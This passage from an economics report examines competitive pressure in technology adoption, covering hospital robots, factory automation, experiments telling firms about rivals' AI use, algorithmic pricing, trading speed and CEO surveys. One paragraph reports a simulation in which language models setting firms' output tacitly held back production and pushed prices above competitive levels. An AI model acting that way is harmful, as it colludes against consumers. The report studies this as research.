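Horn and colleagues conclude that robots brought in new patients but also moved patients between hospitals. If robots had only attracted people who would otherwise have gone without hospital treatment, the two columns would be about the same. The effect at an adopting hospital grew from about 19 percent in the first year to more than 100 percent from the third year on. But the average hospital gained only about eight Medicare prostate cancer patients a year, not counting younger patients or those in managed care plans.

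The patients moved even though the robot had no proven medical advantage for this operation. The only randomized trial that compared it directly with open surgery, published after the period studied, detected no benefit. Hospitals advertised their robots heavily, and patients or their referring doctors may have taken a robot as a sign of quality. A hospital could therefore correctly expect to lose patients without a robot, even if the robot did not improve their health.

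Such losses explain why a hospital might want to match its rivals, but not necessarily why it would want to be first. If patients return as soon as the slower hospital buys its own robot, it loses only what it would have earned in the meantime. The results don't show how fully late adopters recover. Horn and colleagues compared early with late adopters and found a somewhat smaller gain, which suggests that late adopters had fewer patients before they bought a robot than they would have had with one.

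### Neighbors' scanners in Japan

Ikegami, Onishi and Wakamori (2020), in *Induced Physician-Induced Demand*, studied how one hospital's purchase affects its neighbors in Japan. Patients there can go to any hospital, and the government sets the price of each treatment, so a hospital can't win patients back by cutting its prices. The study used government surveys from 2005 to 2014 to count the MRI scanners within one kilometer of each hospital, and looked at the departments that use MRI most, such as neurology and orthopedics.

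A hospital's patient numbers fell by up to 4 percent when a nearby public hospital bought another scanner. Purchases by private hospitals showed no such effect, possibly because private hospitals buy scanners where demand is already growing, which would hide any patients they take from neighbors. Ikegami and colleagues checked that public hospitals' purchases did not follow changes in local demand, so they could use those purchases to isolate the scanner's effect.

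Hospitals that lost patients scanned a larger share of those who remained, so the total number of scans stayed about the same. Ikegami and colleagues call this competition-driven demand in their published article (2021) because it comes from doctors' response to losing patients. In the 2020 draft, they estimate that it adds as much as 11 billion yen a year, about $100 million, to the country's health spending.

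A hospital can only scan more of its patients if it already has a scanner, so the losses in Japan were partly due to a rival's additional equipment, and adopting earlier did not prevent them. Ikegami and colleagues also estimate that the typical scanner was in use less than half of the time it could have been. In *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* (2020), Onishi, Wakamori and colleagues simulated the Japanese market and found that letting hospitals buy scanners freely leads to too many of them.

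Established American hospitals have also lost patients to newcomers. Pennsylvania stopped requiring state approval for new heart surgery centers in 1996, and several opened. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Market Entry?* finds that the newcomers did not significantly change the overall growth of procedures to reopen blocked arteries, but led established hospitals to perform fewer, even though those hospitals had offered the service first.

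### Factories that did not buy robots

Studies of industrial robots cover far more firms and measure losses among those that did not adopt. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed about 55,000 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 adopted robots, but they employed a fifth of manufacturing workers. The adopters hired more workers, while employment at their competitors fell. Overall, a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of an industry using robots was associated with a decline of about 3 percent in the industry's employment.

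In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found a similar division among Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 percent more than they otherwise would have and employed about 10 percent more people. Firms that did not adopt robots lost a substantial number of jobs.

These results fit the worry that a firm without robots will fall behind, but robots may not cause all of the difference. Larger and more productive firms are more likely to buy robots, and they might have taken business from weaker competitors anyway. A firm already in trouble may also be unable to afford one. The shift of workers from non-adopters to adopters is a form of selection among firms. It gives managers a reason to look ahead, but it doesn't show that any of them bought a robot before losing business.

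AI is harder to study in this way. A hospital's surgical robot arrives in a known year and costs millions of dollars, whereas a company can subscribe to an AI service, try it in one department and cancel a month later. Because the company risks so little money, researchers can infer little from the date it subscribed about what it expected to gain. If most firms in an industry start using AI at about the same time, researchers will also have few non-adopters for comparison and will find it difficult to separate the effect of rivals from the effect of a better product reaching everyone at once.

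## Field experiments that told firms what their competitors were doing

Researchers can separate the effect of rivals from the effect of a better product by changing only what some firms believe about their rivals. They ask each firm what share of its competitors already uses a technology, then tell a randomly chosen half of the firms the true share. Afterwards, they ask all the firms what they expect competitors to do next and what they plan to do themselves. Because the half is chosen at random, a clear difference between the two groups' plans shows the effect of the information.

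### Robots in Italy

Cullen and colleagues added an experiment to the Bank of Italy's annual business survey in the spring of 2025. About 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees took part. Each guessed what share of companies of its size and sector used robots or AI. Half of them then saw the figure for their own sector and size class from the previous year's survey, which ranged from 13 percent for larger hotels and restaurants to 61 percent for one group of larger manufacturers.

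Firms' guesses averaged 24.6 percentage points below the survey figure, and 93 percent of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the technologies spread so quickly that firms' beliefs went out of date, and that some adopters keep quiet to protect their advantage. Differing definitions may also explain part of the gap. The survey figure included firms that were only experimenting or that planned to start by the end of 2024, and a manager guessing how many competitors "use" AI might leave those out.

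The table shows what the information changed. Predictive AI makes forecasts from data, and generative AI produces text, images or code.

| | Firms without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using robots or AI by 2027 | 19.3 percent | +8.1 points |
| Firms planning to use robots by 2027 | 37.6 percent | +6.7 points |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI by 2027 | 48.1 percent | +2.1 points |
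| Firms planning to use generative AI by 2027 | 52.2 percent | −0.2 points |

Only the effects on expectations and on robot plans were statistically significant. The AI estimates were imprecise, and the true effects could have been as large as 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. The experiment therefore does not rule out that firms respond to news about AI roughly as much as to news about robots.

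If the information had no effect, a difference in robot plans of 6.7 points or more would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Because the study tested three technologies, the chance that at least one would show a result this unlikely is as high as 9 in 100. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen 2025), the study's public registration, was filed after the team had analyzed these responses, so it can't show which technology they had expected the information to affect.

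The uninformed firms expected fewer than a fifth of their competitors to use robots or AI by 2027, yet more than half of these firms planned to use generative AI themselves. Their plans therefore did not stem from a belief that most rivals were about to adopt.

### From a message to a rate of response

The 6.7-point increase is the effect of receiving a message. Measuring how strongly firms respond to each other requires the effect of expecting more adoption by competitors. A crude estimate is the change in plans divided by the change in expectations, 6.7/8.1, or about 0.8.

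Cullen and colleagues refined this by using the size of each firm's initial mistake. A firm that had guessed almost correctly learned little from the message, while a firm that was 40 points too low learned a lot. If beliefs about competitors matter, the second firm should change its plans more. The calculation has two stages:

- The first stage measures how far the message moved expectations. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors, the message raised its forecast of their adoption by about 0.34 points.
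- The second stage relates firms' plans to only that part of the forecast. The message raised the chance that a firm planned to use robots by about 0.24 points for each point of underestimation, which is roughly 0.7 times the change in the forecast.

The estimate is 0.704, which means that if a firm expects 10 more of every 100 competitors to adopt, its own chance of planning to use robots rises by about 7 percentage points. This result is much less likely to be due to chance than the simple difference between the two halves.

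Among uninformed firms, those that expected more adoption by competitors were more likely to plan to use each of the three technologies. This comparison alone would be misleading, because a manager who is enthusiastic about AI may both plan to use it and assume that others will. When Cullen and colleagues used only the changes in belief that the message caused, the link remained for robots but disappeared for AI.

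The estimate has some weaknesses. The message combined robots and AI, so a firm that read "59 percent" could not tell how many competitors had robots. Most firms also filled in the survey on their own, so they could go back and correct their first guess after seeing the answer, and a minority did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced all the guesses with predictions based on characteristics such as a firm's exports and its current use of AI. These predictions captured only about 28 percent of the variation in guesses, which probably makes the estimate less precise and, if anything, too small. The method also gives more weight to the firms that were most mistaken.

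At face value, a response of 0.7 implies strong feedback. If a subsidy initially raised adoption by 1 percentage point and firms kept responding to each other at this rate, the total increase would be about 3.4 points. However, the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, so the experiment can't rule out a response of 1 or more, which could make a mistaken belief self-fulfilling.

### AI investment in twelve countries

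In *Innovation without Borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI alone, using a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission conduct mainly by telephone. According to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Innovation Across Borders*, the study ran from November 19 to December 15, 2025. The 3,316 firms came from twelve EU countries, and more than half had fewer than 15 employees.

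Each firm guessed what share of similar firms in its own country had invested in AI by June 2025, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers then read the true figures to half of the firms, describing them as information about "potential competitors". Firms had underestimated investment by 14 percentage points at home and 7 percentage points in the three large countries. In all twelve countries, firms believed the three large countries were ahead of their own, although six of the twelve were above the three-country average.

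The firms then said what percentage of their total investment over the next twelve months would go to AI. The average was 8.33 percent without the information and 10.13 percent with it, an increase of more than a fifth. By the two-stage method, each additional percentage point in the expected share of domestic competitors investing in AI raised AI's share of a firm's planned investment by 0.570 percentage points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no detectable effect on that share, even though the information had changed those expectations too.

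The 0.570 figure implies a very large response. If a firm expected 10 more of every 100 domestic competitors to invest in AI, it would raise AI's share of its own investment by 5.7 points, from only about 8 percent. But the domestic and foreign estimates depend on each other, because firms that were wrong about one group were usually wrong about the other. The foreign estimate was −0.224. If the true foreign effect is instead zero, the average changes in plans and expectations imply a domestic response closer to 0.4. The evidence that firms respond to domestic competitors is therefore stronger than the evidence about the size of the response.

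### Why the two experiments seem to disagree about AI

News about competitors raised planned AI investment in the twelve-country study but had no clear effect on planned AI use in the Italian study. The main difference between the studies is that the Italian one measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, while the twelve-country one measured how much of a firm's investment would go to AI.

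About 78 percent of the uninformed firms in the twelve-country study already planned to invest something in AI, so most of the room for change was in how much they planned to invest. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned any AI investment, the effect of expectations about domestic competitors was no longer statistically significant (0.544, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 1.3). The Italian estimates for AI were close to zero, with margins of error reaching about 0.5, so the two experiments are compatible on whether firms planned to invest at all.

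Firms in the Italian survey reported whether they planned experimental, limited or extensive use of AI. The main analysis doesn't distinguish between these levels, so a firm that switched its plan from experimental to extensive use would count as unchanged. Reanalyzing those answers could show whether Italian firms also planned to use AI more extensively after learning about their competitors.

The Italian message may also have been a poor test of how firms respond to AI adoption because it combined AI with robots. Cullen and colleagues offer another explanation, that firms feel less urgency when their competitors are mostly experimenting, as most Italian AI users were. The twelve-country results weaken this explanation, since firms in those countries responded to news about AI even though only 9 percent reported using it significantly.

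### Fear of falling behind or learning from others

Firms could have responded because they feared falling behind, because the news made the technology look more useful, or for both reasons. Neither experiment measured whether firms' opinion of the technology changed, so the 0.704 and 0.570 figures may combine the two reactions.

Both research teams tried to separate learning from fear of rivals by comparing markets. A monopolist can learn from similar firms but has no rivals to fear, so if fear matters, the response should be weaker in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales. One team found this pattern and the other found the opposite.

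| Response to each extra point of expected adoption by competitors | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Italy: chance of planning to use robots | 0.567 | 0.734 |
| Twelve EU countries: AI's share of investment | 0.803 | 0.418 |

The conflict may be due to chance, since in both studies the difference between the two kinds of market is small compared with its uncertainty. The higher figure for less concentrated markets in the twelve-country study is especially doubtful. Baumann and colleagues warn that the information moved expectations too weakly in those markets for a reliable estimate. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic competitors, the information raised AI's share of planned investment by almost the same amount in both kinds of market (0.144 and 0.135 points), but it moved expectations about those competitors only half as much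 in the less concentrated markets. The response looks larger there mainly because it is calculated by dividing the change in plans by the change in expectations.

Concentration is also a poor measure of how much firms fear each other. The theory of preemption applies most directly to highly concentrated markets, such as a town with two newspapers. In a market with hundreds of small firms, one rival's purchase hardly matters. Even a precise result in either direction would not show whether firms were reacting to fear of their rivals or learning from them.

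Baumann and colleagues also found larger responses among smaller firms, firms that export less and firms whose products don't cross borders easily. They interpret this as a sign of competition because such firms depend more on the domestic market. But in each comparison, the information changed one group's expectations too little for a reliable estimate. The contrast between domestic and foreign competitors also doesn't show whether firms are responding to competition or learning from their competitors, because a domestic competitor is a closer threat but its experience is also a better guide to what AI could do for a similar firm nearby.

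An experiment in Germany did measure what firms thought of the technology. It began in June 2024 in a large survey of German firms, according to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2024). *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2025) reports that firms were randomly given information about AI's documented productivity gains and about how many firms in their industry had adopted it. Firms then rated AI's potential more highly, including those that had already thought well of it. The information about competitors also had direct effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, as one would expect if they anticipated tougher competition. Firms that did not yet use it became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of falling behind, since that fear should have made them expect worse results.

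### Ethiopian firms that did not feel threatened

Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and Management Upgrading*, came closer to isolating the fear of competitors. They studied about 1,000 firms in and around Addis Ababa, looking at management training, which can improve a firm much as a new technology does. They grouped firms by similarity in sector, location, size and age, and gave three randomly chosen firms in each group free access to an online marketing course. They then asked the remaining firms how much they would pay for it.

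In 2022, the researchers told some of these firms that three close competitors had received the course. In 2023, some firms heard that the researchers had already offered the course to several competitors, and the others heard that very few Ethiopian firms had received an offer. A third version, in 2024, used a newspaper report about a government proposal to make it easier for foreign firms to enter the market.

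In the first two versions, the competitors had not chosen to buy the course, so firms could learn little from their access about whether the course was worth the money. This largely removes the learning motive, which the European experiments could not do. If firms feared being left behind, they should have offered more for the course after getting the message. Without a message, the average offer was only about $5, and none of the three messages significantly raised it, even though the 2023 and 2024 messages made firms expect stronger competition.

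The managers' answers suggest why. About 55 percent were not worried about competition, and 45 percent expected their own profits to rise when a competitor received training. Many thought that a better-run competitor would change its products and leave more room for theirs, or that they could copy what it learned. Most (89 percent) agreed that it is better to move away from competitors' business practices. A manager who expects to benefit from a rival's improvement has less reason to fear it or to pay for the same improvement.

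A marketing course in Addis Ababa is very different from a robot in an Italian factory, and European manufacturers may well feel more threatened than the firms Abebe and colleagues studied, which were generally profitable and faced weak competition. Still, the German results show directly that information about competitors can change firms' opinion of a technology, while the European experiments provide only indirect evidence of fear. A stronger test in Europe would be to tell firms about competitors that had received robots through a subsidy lottery. The robots would make those competitors stronger, but would not show that the competitors thought robots were worth the full price.

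### Catching up and getting there first

Even if fear explained the whole response, these results would be better evidence of catching up than of preemption. The European messages described what competitors had already done, and a firm that learns that 59 percent of similar companies use robots or AI can no longer be first. The news also made the Italian firms more eager to use robots, so they behaved more like the newspapers in the "matching" example than those in the "racing" example.

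To test preemption directly, researchers would need to tell firms that their competitors had not yet adopted but were about to, and ask each firm when it planned to adopt. The Italian survey asked only about use by 2027, so a firm that moved a purchase from 2027 to 2026 would have given the same answer. A firm that added robots to its plans might have been moving up a later purchase or considering one for the first time.

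### Whether the plans became purchases

Stated plans don't commit firms to anything. About 23 percent of Italian firms used robots in 2025, and 38 percent of the uninformed firms planned to use them by 2027. That would be a steep rise for a technology that had been spreading slowly, so some of the plans were probably optimistic. Firms may also have wanted to sound up to date after hearing about their competitors. Cullen and colleagues think this unlikely, because it should have raised the answers about AI as well as robots. That argument doesn't work for the twelve-country study, where the answers about AI did rise.

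Only the German study has reported what firms did later. Menkhoff found that AI adoption was more likely one year after the experiment in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is evidence that information can change what firms do, but only for that group. Menkhoff also links the later adoption to firms' higher opinion of AI's productivity, which suggests that they were responding more to what they had learned about AI than to fear of competitors.

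The Italian team planned to question firms again after about twelve months and compare their answers with official records, such as tax and customs data, which could show whether informed firms bought more from robot suppliers. The February 2026 version of the study reports only plans. In the twelve-country experiment, the investment plans run to late 2026, so comparing them with actual spending has only recently become possible.

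### Information campaigns

Both European teams suggest that governments could speed up adoption by telling firms how many of their competitors already use a technology. In the European Central Bank's edition of the twelve-country study, Baumann and colleagues recommend such campaigns particularly for countries and industries where adoption lags. They think firms may underinvest because their estimates of competitors' adoption are too low, which subsidies alone would not correct. A campaign would cost little, and the experiments show that a single message can change firms' plans.

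The experiments don't show that the additional investment would pay off. If many competitors have found that a technology works, telling other firms about its adoption passes on useful knowledge. If most are still experimenting, a high adoption figure is weak evidence of the technology's value, and firms may copy each other's trials without learning much. And if much of each firm's gain comes from taking business from competitors, a campaign could raise spending by more than it raises the industry's total profits.

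Accurate figures can also slow adoption. In the twelve-country study, firms that had overestimated their domestic competitors' AI investment scaled back their own plans when they learned the true figures. Few firms had overestimated it in 2025, but in an industry where many firms overestimate their rivals' adoption, the same kind of information campaign could slow a rush to adopt.

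## Automated pricing and trading: firms that already handed over decisions

The European experiments recorded what firms planned to buy, but some retailers and trading firms already let software set prices or place trades without a person approving each decision. They automated largely for speed, since a person can't reprice thousands of products every hour or respond to a market in a thousandth of a second. Their records help show whether a rival's automation hurts firms that hold back, and so whether firms have a reason to adopt early.

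### How faster repricing softens competition

A pricing algorithm is a formula that sets a retailer's price using information that often includes rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two could change a price within an hour, one updated once a day, and two updated once a week, early on Sunday morning. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest made 13 and 34 percent more price changes than usual over the next three days.

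The retailer that updated its prices most often also had the lowest prices. For identical products, the retailer that updated daily charged about 10 percent more, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 percent more.

Brown and MacKay explain this with a model of two competing stores. If both set prices once a week at the same moment, each is tempted to undercut the other, which can't respond for a week. If one store can reprice within minutes, the slow store knows its rival will answer any price cut almost immediately. Cutting prices then wins few customers, so the slow store charges more. The fast store undercuts it but still charges more than it would if both stores set prices weekly.

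| | Slower store's price | Faster store's price | Slower store's profit | Faster store's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both update weekly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One also updates midweek | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One updates almost instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Both update equally fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When its rival starts updating prices midweek, the slower store loses a tenth of its sales but earns 8 percent more. If it caught up, both stores would return to their original profits, so it does better to stay slow. The stores' adoption decisions are therefore strategic substitutes. Hospitals without a surgical robot, by contrast, lost patients and got nothing in return.

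The stores still have a reason to race, because the faster one earns more than the slower one. Suppose the profits in the table are yearly, the software's price falls by 10 percent a year, and the stores discount future profits at the same rate. A store with the exclusive right to upgrade to midweek updates would buy the software when its price fell to 1.05. If its rival could upgrade first, the store would buy at 1.30, about two years earlier. Even then, both stores would be better off than if the software had never existed.

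### Rules that keep running

The last row of the table assumes that each store reconsiders its price at every update. Both stores can earn more if each leaves a fixed rule running. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe one such rule, which cuts a store's price by one cent for every three cents its rival cuts. If both stores in the model use this kind of rule, with the right starting point, each charges 1.50 and earns 1.50, as much as if they had agreed on prices. Neither gains by undercutting, because the other's price would follow.

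The rule works because its owner does not override it. A manager who reconsidered every price would often want to depart from the rule, and the rival would know that. Handing over the decision therefore helps make the high price possible, whether or not it saves labor.

Pricing rules can also go badly wrong when nobody monitors them. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

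### Gas stations in Germany

German gas stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so pricing software can easily track competitors' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses prices from every German station between 2016 and 2018 to study software that became widely available in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from stations' pricing. For each station, they found the week when each of three measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers,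 describe a later version of the study that replaced the size of price changes with responses to oil prices and local weather. That version identified about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

Stations that adopt may differ from the rest, for example by having better managers, so the researchers relied on differences between brands, such as Shell and Aral. A brand's headquarters may subsidize new equipment, and that decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one station. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, its retail price minus the wholesale price, by about 9 percent in the 2021 version and 15 percent in the later one.

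The increase depended on what nearby competitors did. These are the 2021 results by zip code.

| Stations in the zip code | Effect on average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | +38 percent |

In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

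In areas with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Fixed rules could also produce high margins, but learning more easily explains the long delay.

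If these results are right, a station had little reason to fear its competitor's software. Its margins did not fall when only the competitor adopted, and they rose when both did. A station might even have hoped that its competitor would adopt. Adoption decisions of this kind are strategic complements, but adopting first brings no advantage, so firms have no reason to preempt their rivals.

However, the records cover prices but not how much fuel each station sold. A station that adopted alone could have taken customers from its neighbor without changing the average margin. Some stations the researchers counted as adopters may also have changed their pricing for other reasons.

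The records also don't show how much control the owners gave up. According to Clark and Ershov, software developers say that a large majority of users let the algorithms run without human intervention. This claim comes from the companies selling the software, but it is consistent with how quickly these stations respond.

### Newer evidence on automated pricing

Later research suggests that a single automated firm can be enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm that reprices faster than its rival and keeps the same pricing rule for a long time. Under this rule, the firm quickly undercuts the rival whenever the rival charges less than a target price. The rival therefore earns the most by charging the target price, even if it cares only about this week's profit. The automated firm can earn more than its share of the profit the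 two would make by colluding, and customers can be worse off than under collusion.

The rival will settle on a higher price even if it does not know about the algorithm. When it experiments with prices, it will find that price cuts bring in few extra customers because the algorithm has already responded. In this model, a firm gains much more from being the automated one than the German results suggest.

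Brown and MacKay also report field evidence from Byrne and co-authors (2025), who found that differences in pricing speed raise prices. They studied a gasoline retailer that lost its ability to see and respond to rivals' prices quickly because of a legal settlement. The case is valuable because the change in speed came from the settlement, not the retailer's own business plans. It supports the idea that one fast firm can affect a whole market. In the German study, by contrast, margins did not change until every station had adopted.

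Language models can set business strategy, not only prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had them choose output and investment for firms in simulated markets. The models saw past prices and profits but not the formulas behind them. When they competed with each other, they held back output, and prices sometimes reached at least twice the competitive benchmark. The models competed normally against programs that always chose the most profitable response to recent conditions. Making a few of the largest firms use such programs brought prices back down.

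These were simulations, so they are weaker evidence about real markets than the gasoline studies. They also began with the models already making the decisions, so they could not show whether an owner would hand over those decisions out of fear of a competitor.

### The race for speed in trading

In financial markets, a firm that is slightly slower than a competitor can end up with nothing. A futures contract on the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, while a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date. The first firm to notice can buy at the old price in New York and sell at the new one in Chicago. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so a firm whose order arrives just afterward misses the trade.

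High-frequency traders have spent heavily to be first. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and the New York area, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5.

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how such spending affected the price gaps between the two markets. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the gaps remained just as profitable. Their number varied mainly with market volatility. The researchers estimated that this one pair of investments offered the fastest traders about $75 million a year.

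In the two-firm adoption race, the threat of preemption could eliminate the leader's advantage once and for all, whereas trading firms compete for the prize again every time a price jumps. Each improvement in speed raises the speed needed to win, so a firm that stops investing can lose its place even if its equipment was recently the best available.

In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, ordinary investors pay for this race. When news arrives, a firm that has offered to sell shares at a posted price tries to withdraw the offer, but many others are trying to buy at that price first, and one of them often succeeds. The firm covers these losses by widening the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Newspaper publishers and theater owners who bought too early bore much of the cost themselves.

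In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later observed these races directly, using exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so reveal the losers as well as the winner. They found about one race per minute for each share in Britain's FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

Economists disagree about the value of fast trading. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) summarizes both sides. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) describe a socially wasteful arms race in which each firm spends more and more to shorten its delay. Jovanovic and Menkveld (2016) argue that fast traders can update outdated offers before others exploit them, which makes them more willing to trade and helps buyers and sellers who arrive at different times. Both can be true, since quick updates may help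 a market even if making them a millionth of a second faster does not.

### Removing the reward for being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as one second, and then carry out all matching trades at a single price.

Suppose one firm is 3 thousandths of a second faster than another, and the exchange holds an auction every second. The lead matters only if news arrives so late that only the faster firm can get its order in before the auction. That happens about 3 times in 1,000. Otherwise both firms' orders arrive in time, and they must compete by offering a better price, which passes the gain to the other side of the trade.

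Batch auctions reduce what a firm can gain by being faster, and this remedy does not depend on changing what firms expect of each other. The model resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which investing in speed is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so one firm's promise to slow down would not lead its rivals to do the same.

They would not return the decisions to people, however, because a second is still too short for a person to study a trade and approve it. A rule that ends a race for speed may therefore leave software making just as many decisions.

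Exchanges have been slow to change. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) asks whether competition between exchanges would lead them to adopt designs that avoid the race. The later version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), reports that all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously in 2020.

### When every investment firm buys AI

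Investment firms also use AI for slower decisions, such as predicting which shares will do well over the coming months. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which firms' AI systems learn from similar data and so find similar patterns. When many firms trade on the same pattern, prices adjust and the profit disappears sooner. With the values Meng and Chen choose, a pattern loses half its profitability in about five years if no firms use AI, but in 18 months if 70 percent do.

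Suppose AI is worth 10 a year to a firm that is its only user, loses 1 in value for every tenth of the industry that adopts it, and costs 4. If firms cared only about profit, adoption would stop at 60 percent, when the value of AI had fallen to its cost.

Meng and Chen add pressure on managers, who risk their reputations if they act differently from their peers. If being the only manager without AI in the example would do career damage equivalent to losing 5, the last manager will adopt once everyone else has, even though AI is by then worthless to the firm and still costs 4. In Meng and Chen's own equilibrium, the gains from AI just cover its costs, so the investment leaves firms no better off. They call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

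The model produces this outcome only if the career pressure is strong enough. Expectations then matter, because a manager who thinks most peers will hold back feels less pressure to adopt. But the manager fears looking out of step, whereas a newspaper publisher who preempts a rival fears losing readers. Owners could remove much of the pressure by judging managers on results alone.

The claim that nobody gains is also open to question, because Meng and Chen let costs differ between firms and require only that the firm on the borderline of adopting break even. A firm with lower costs could still profit, so the industry's total gains may not be zero.

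The evidence for the model is weak because it comes largely from simulations, which Meng and Chen tuned to resemble real data and describe as a first step. In these simulations, institutions' portfolios became 42 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024, and the returns of AI-using funds moved closer together. Meng and Chen also examined actual company filings, where AI-related terms became more than 50 times as frequent over the same period, but a firm can mention AI without relying on it for decisions.

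### Whether firms moved before their rivals

Neither the pricing nor the trading evidence establishes that firms automated because they expected rivals to do so first. In Germany, most gas stations counted as adopters changed their pricing around the time the software became widely available, and brand headquarters may have influenced many of their decisions. The stations that adopted in mid-2017 could not have been responding to higher margins in areas with automated pricing, because those margins appeared only about a year later. They may have expected competitors to adopt, but they may also have believed the software companies' promises or followed their brand.

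The online retailers provide some evidence against a general rush. Two of the five updated prices weekly throughout the 18 months of data, although they competed with retailers that could update hourly. Upgrading may have been too disruptive for them, or they may have found, as in Brown and MacKay's model, that being slower did them little harm.

Anticipation is more plausible in trading, where a firm that waits until it has been beaten loses money while it catches up. When the Spread Networks cable opened, industry observers were already warning that firms active in both cities would have to use it to survive. But the studies of trading measure price gaps and races, not the dates each firm ordered faster equipment. To distinguish anticipation from reaction, researchers would need those dates and evidence of what each firm knew at the time about its rivals' orders.

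## Surveys: why companies say they adopt AI and how much they let it decide

Several organizations have asked managers what they were thinking, because price records and order dates don't show it. Most of the recent surveys come from companies that sell AI or help others install it. The surveys cover both the decision to pay for AI and the separate decision to let it act without a person's approval.

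### What IBM asked chief executives

The best-known figure on motives comes from IBM, which sells AI software and consulting. In early 2025, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), 64 percent said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value.

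The statement covers "some technologies", not AI alone, and it gives no amounts. A chief executive who spent 1 percent of the technology budget this way could agree with it as honestly as one who spent half. Mousicos (2025), in *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO*, presented the result as a finding about most AI spending, which the question did not measure. (FOMO is the fear of missing out.)

The same chief executives also described themselves as careful. IBM (2025) reports in its press release that only 37 percent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, and 65 percent said their organizations favored uses of AI based on expected return. The shares who agreed with this last statement and with the one about falling behind add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent must have agreed with both.

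IBM repeated the survey in early 2026. In the Asia-Pacific region, 76 percent of chief executives agreed with the statement about falling behind, according to CRN Asia's *APAC CEOs outpace global peers in AI confidence, IBM study reveals*. The Manila Times' *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind* (2026) gives 73 percent for the Philippines. Both figures are higher than the global 64 percent from 2025, but they don't show that the fear has grown, because parts of the region may already have been above the global average. In India, for example, IBM reported 69 percent in 2025.

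### Different reasons behind the same answer

Four chief executives might all agree with IBM's statement but buy an AI system this year for different reasons. The first has already lost customers to a competitor that uses AI. The second has heard that a competitor will buy a system next year and wants to have one first. The third sees competitors buying and concludes that the technology must work. The fourth worries about competitors but would have bought the system anyway to cut costs. Only the second is trying to preempt a rival.

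Other questions in the survey have the same problem. In 2025, 61 percent said that competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI. That suggests an advantage from having the best technology rather than having it first, so a firm that agrees might sensibly wait for a better model. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, IBM (2025) found that 64 percent thought the potential productivity gains were so great that they must accept significant risk to stay competitive. This statement combines the technology's benefits with pressure from rivals, so agreement can't show which mattered more.

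To separate these motives, a survey would at least have to ask firms what they think their competitors use now and will use later, as the Italian survey by Cullen and colleagues did.

### Large companies and ordinary ones

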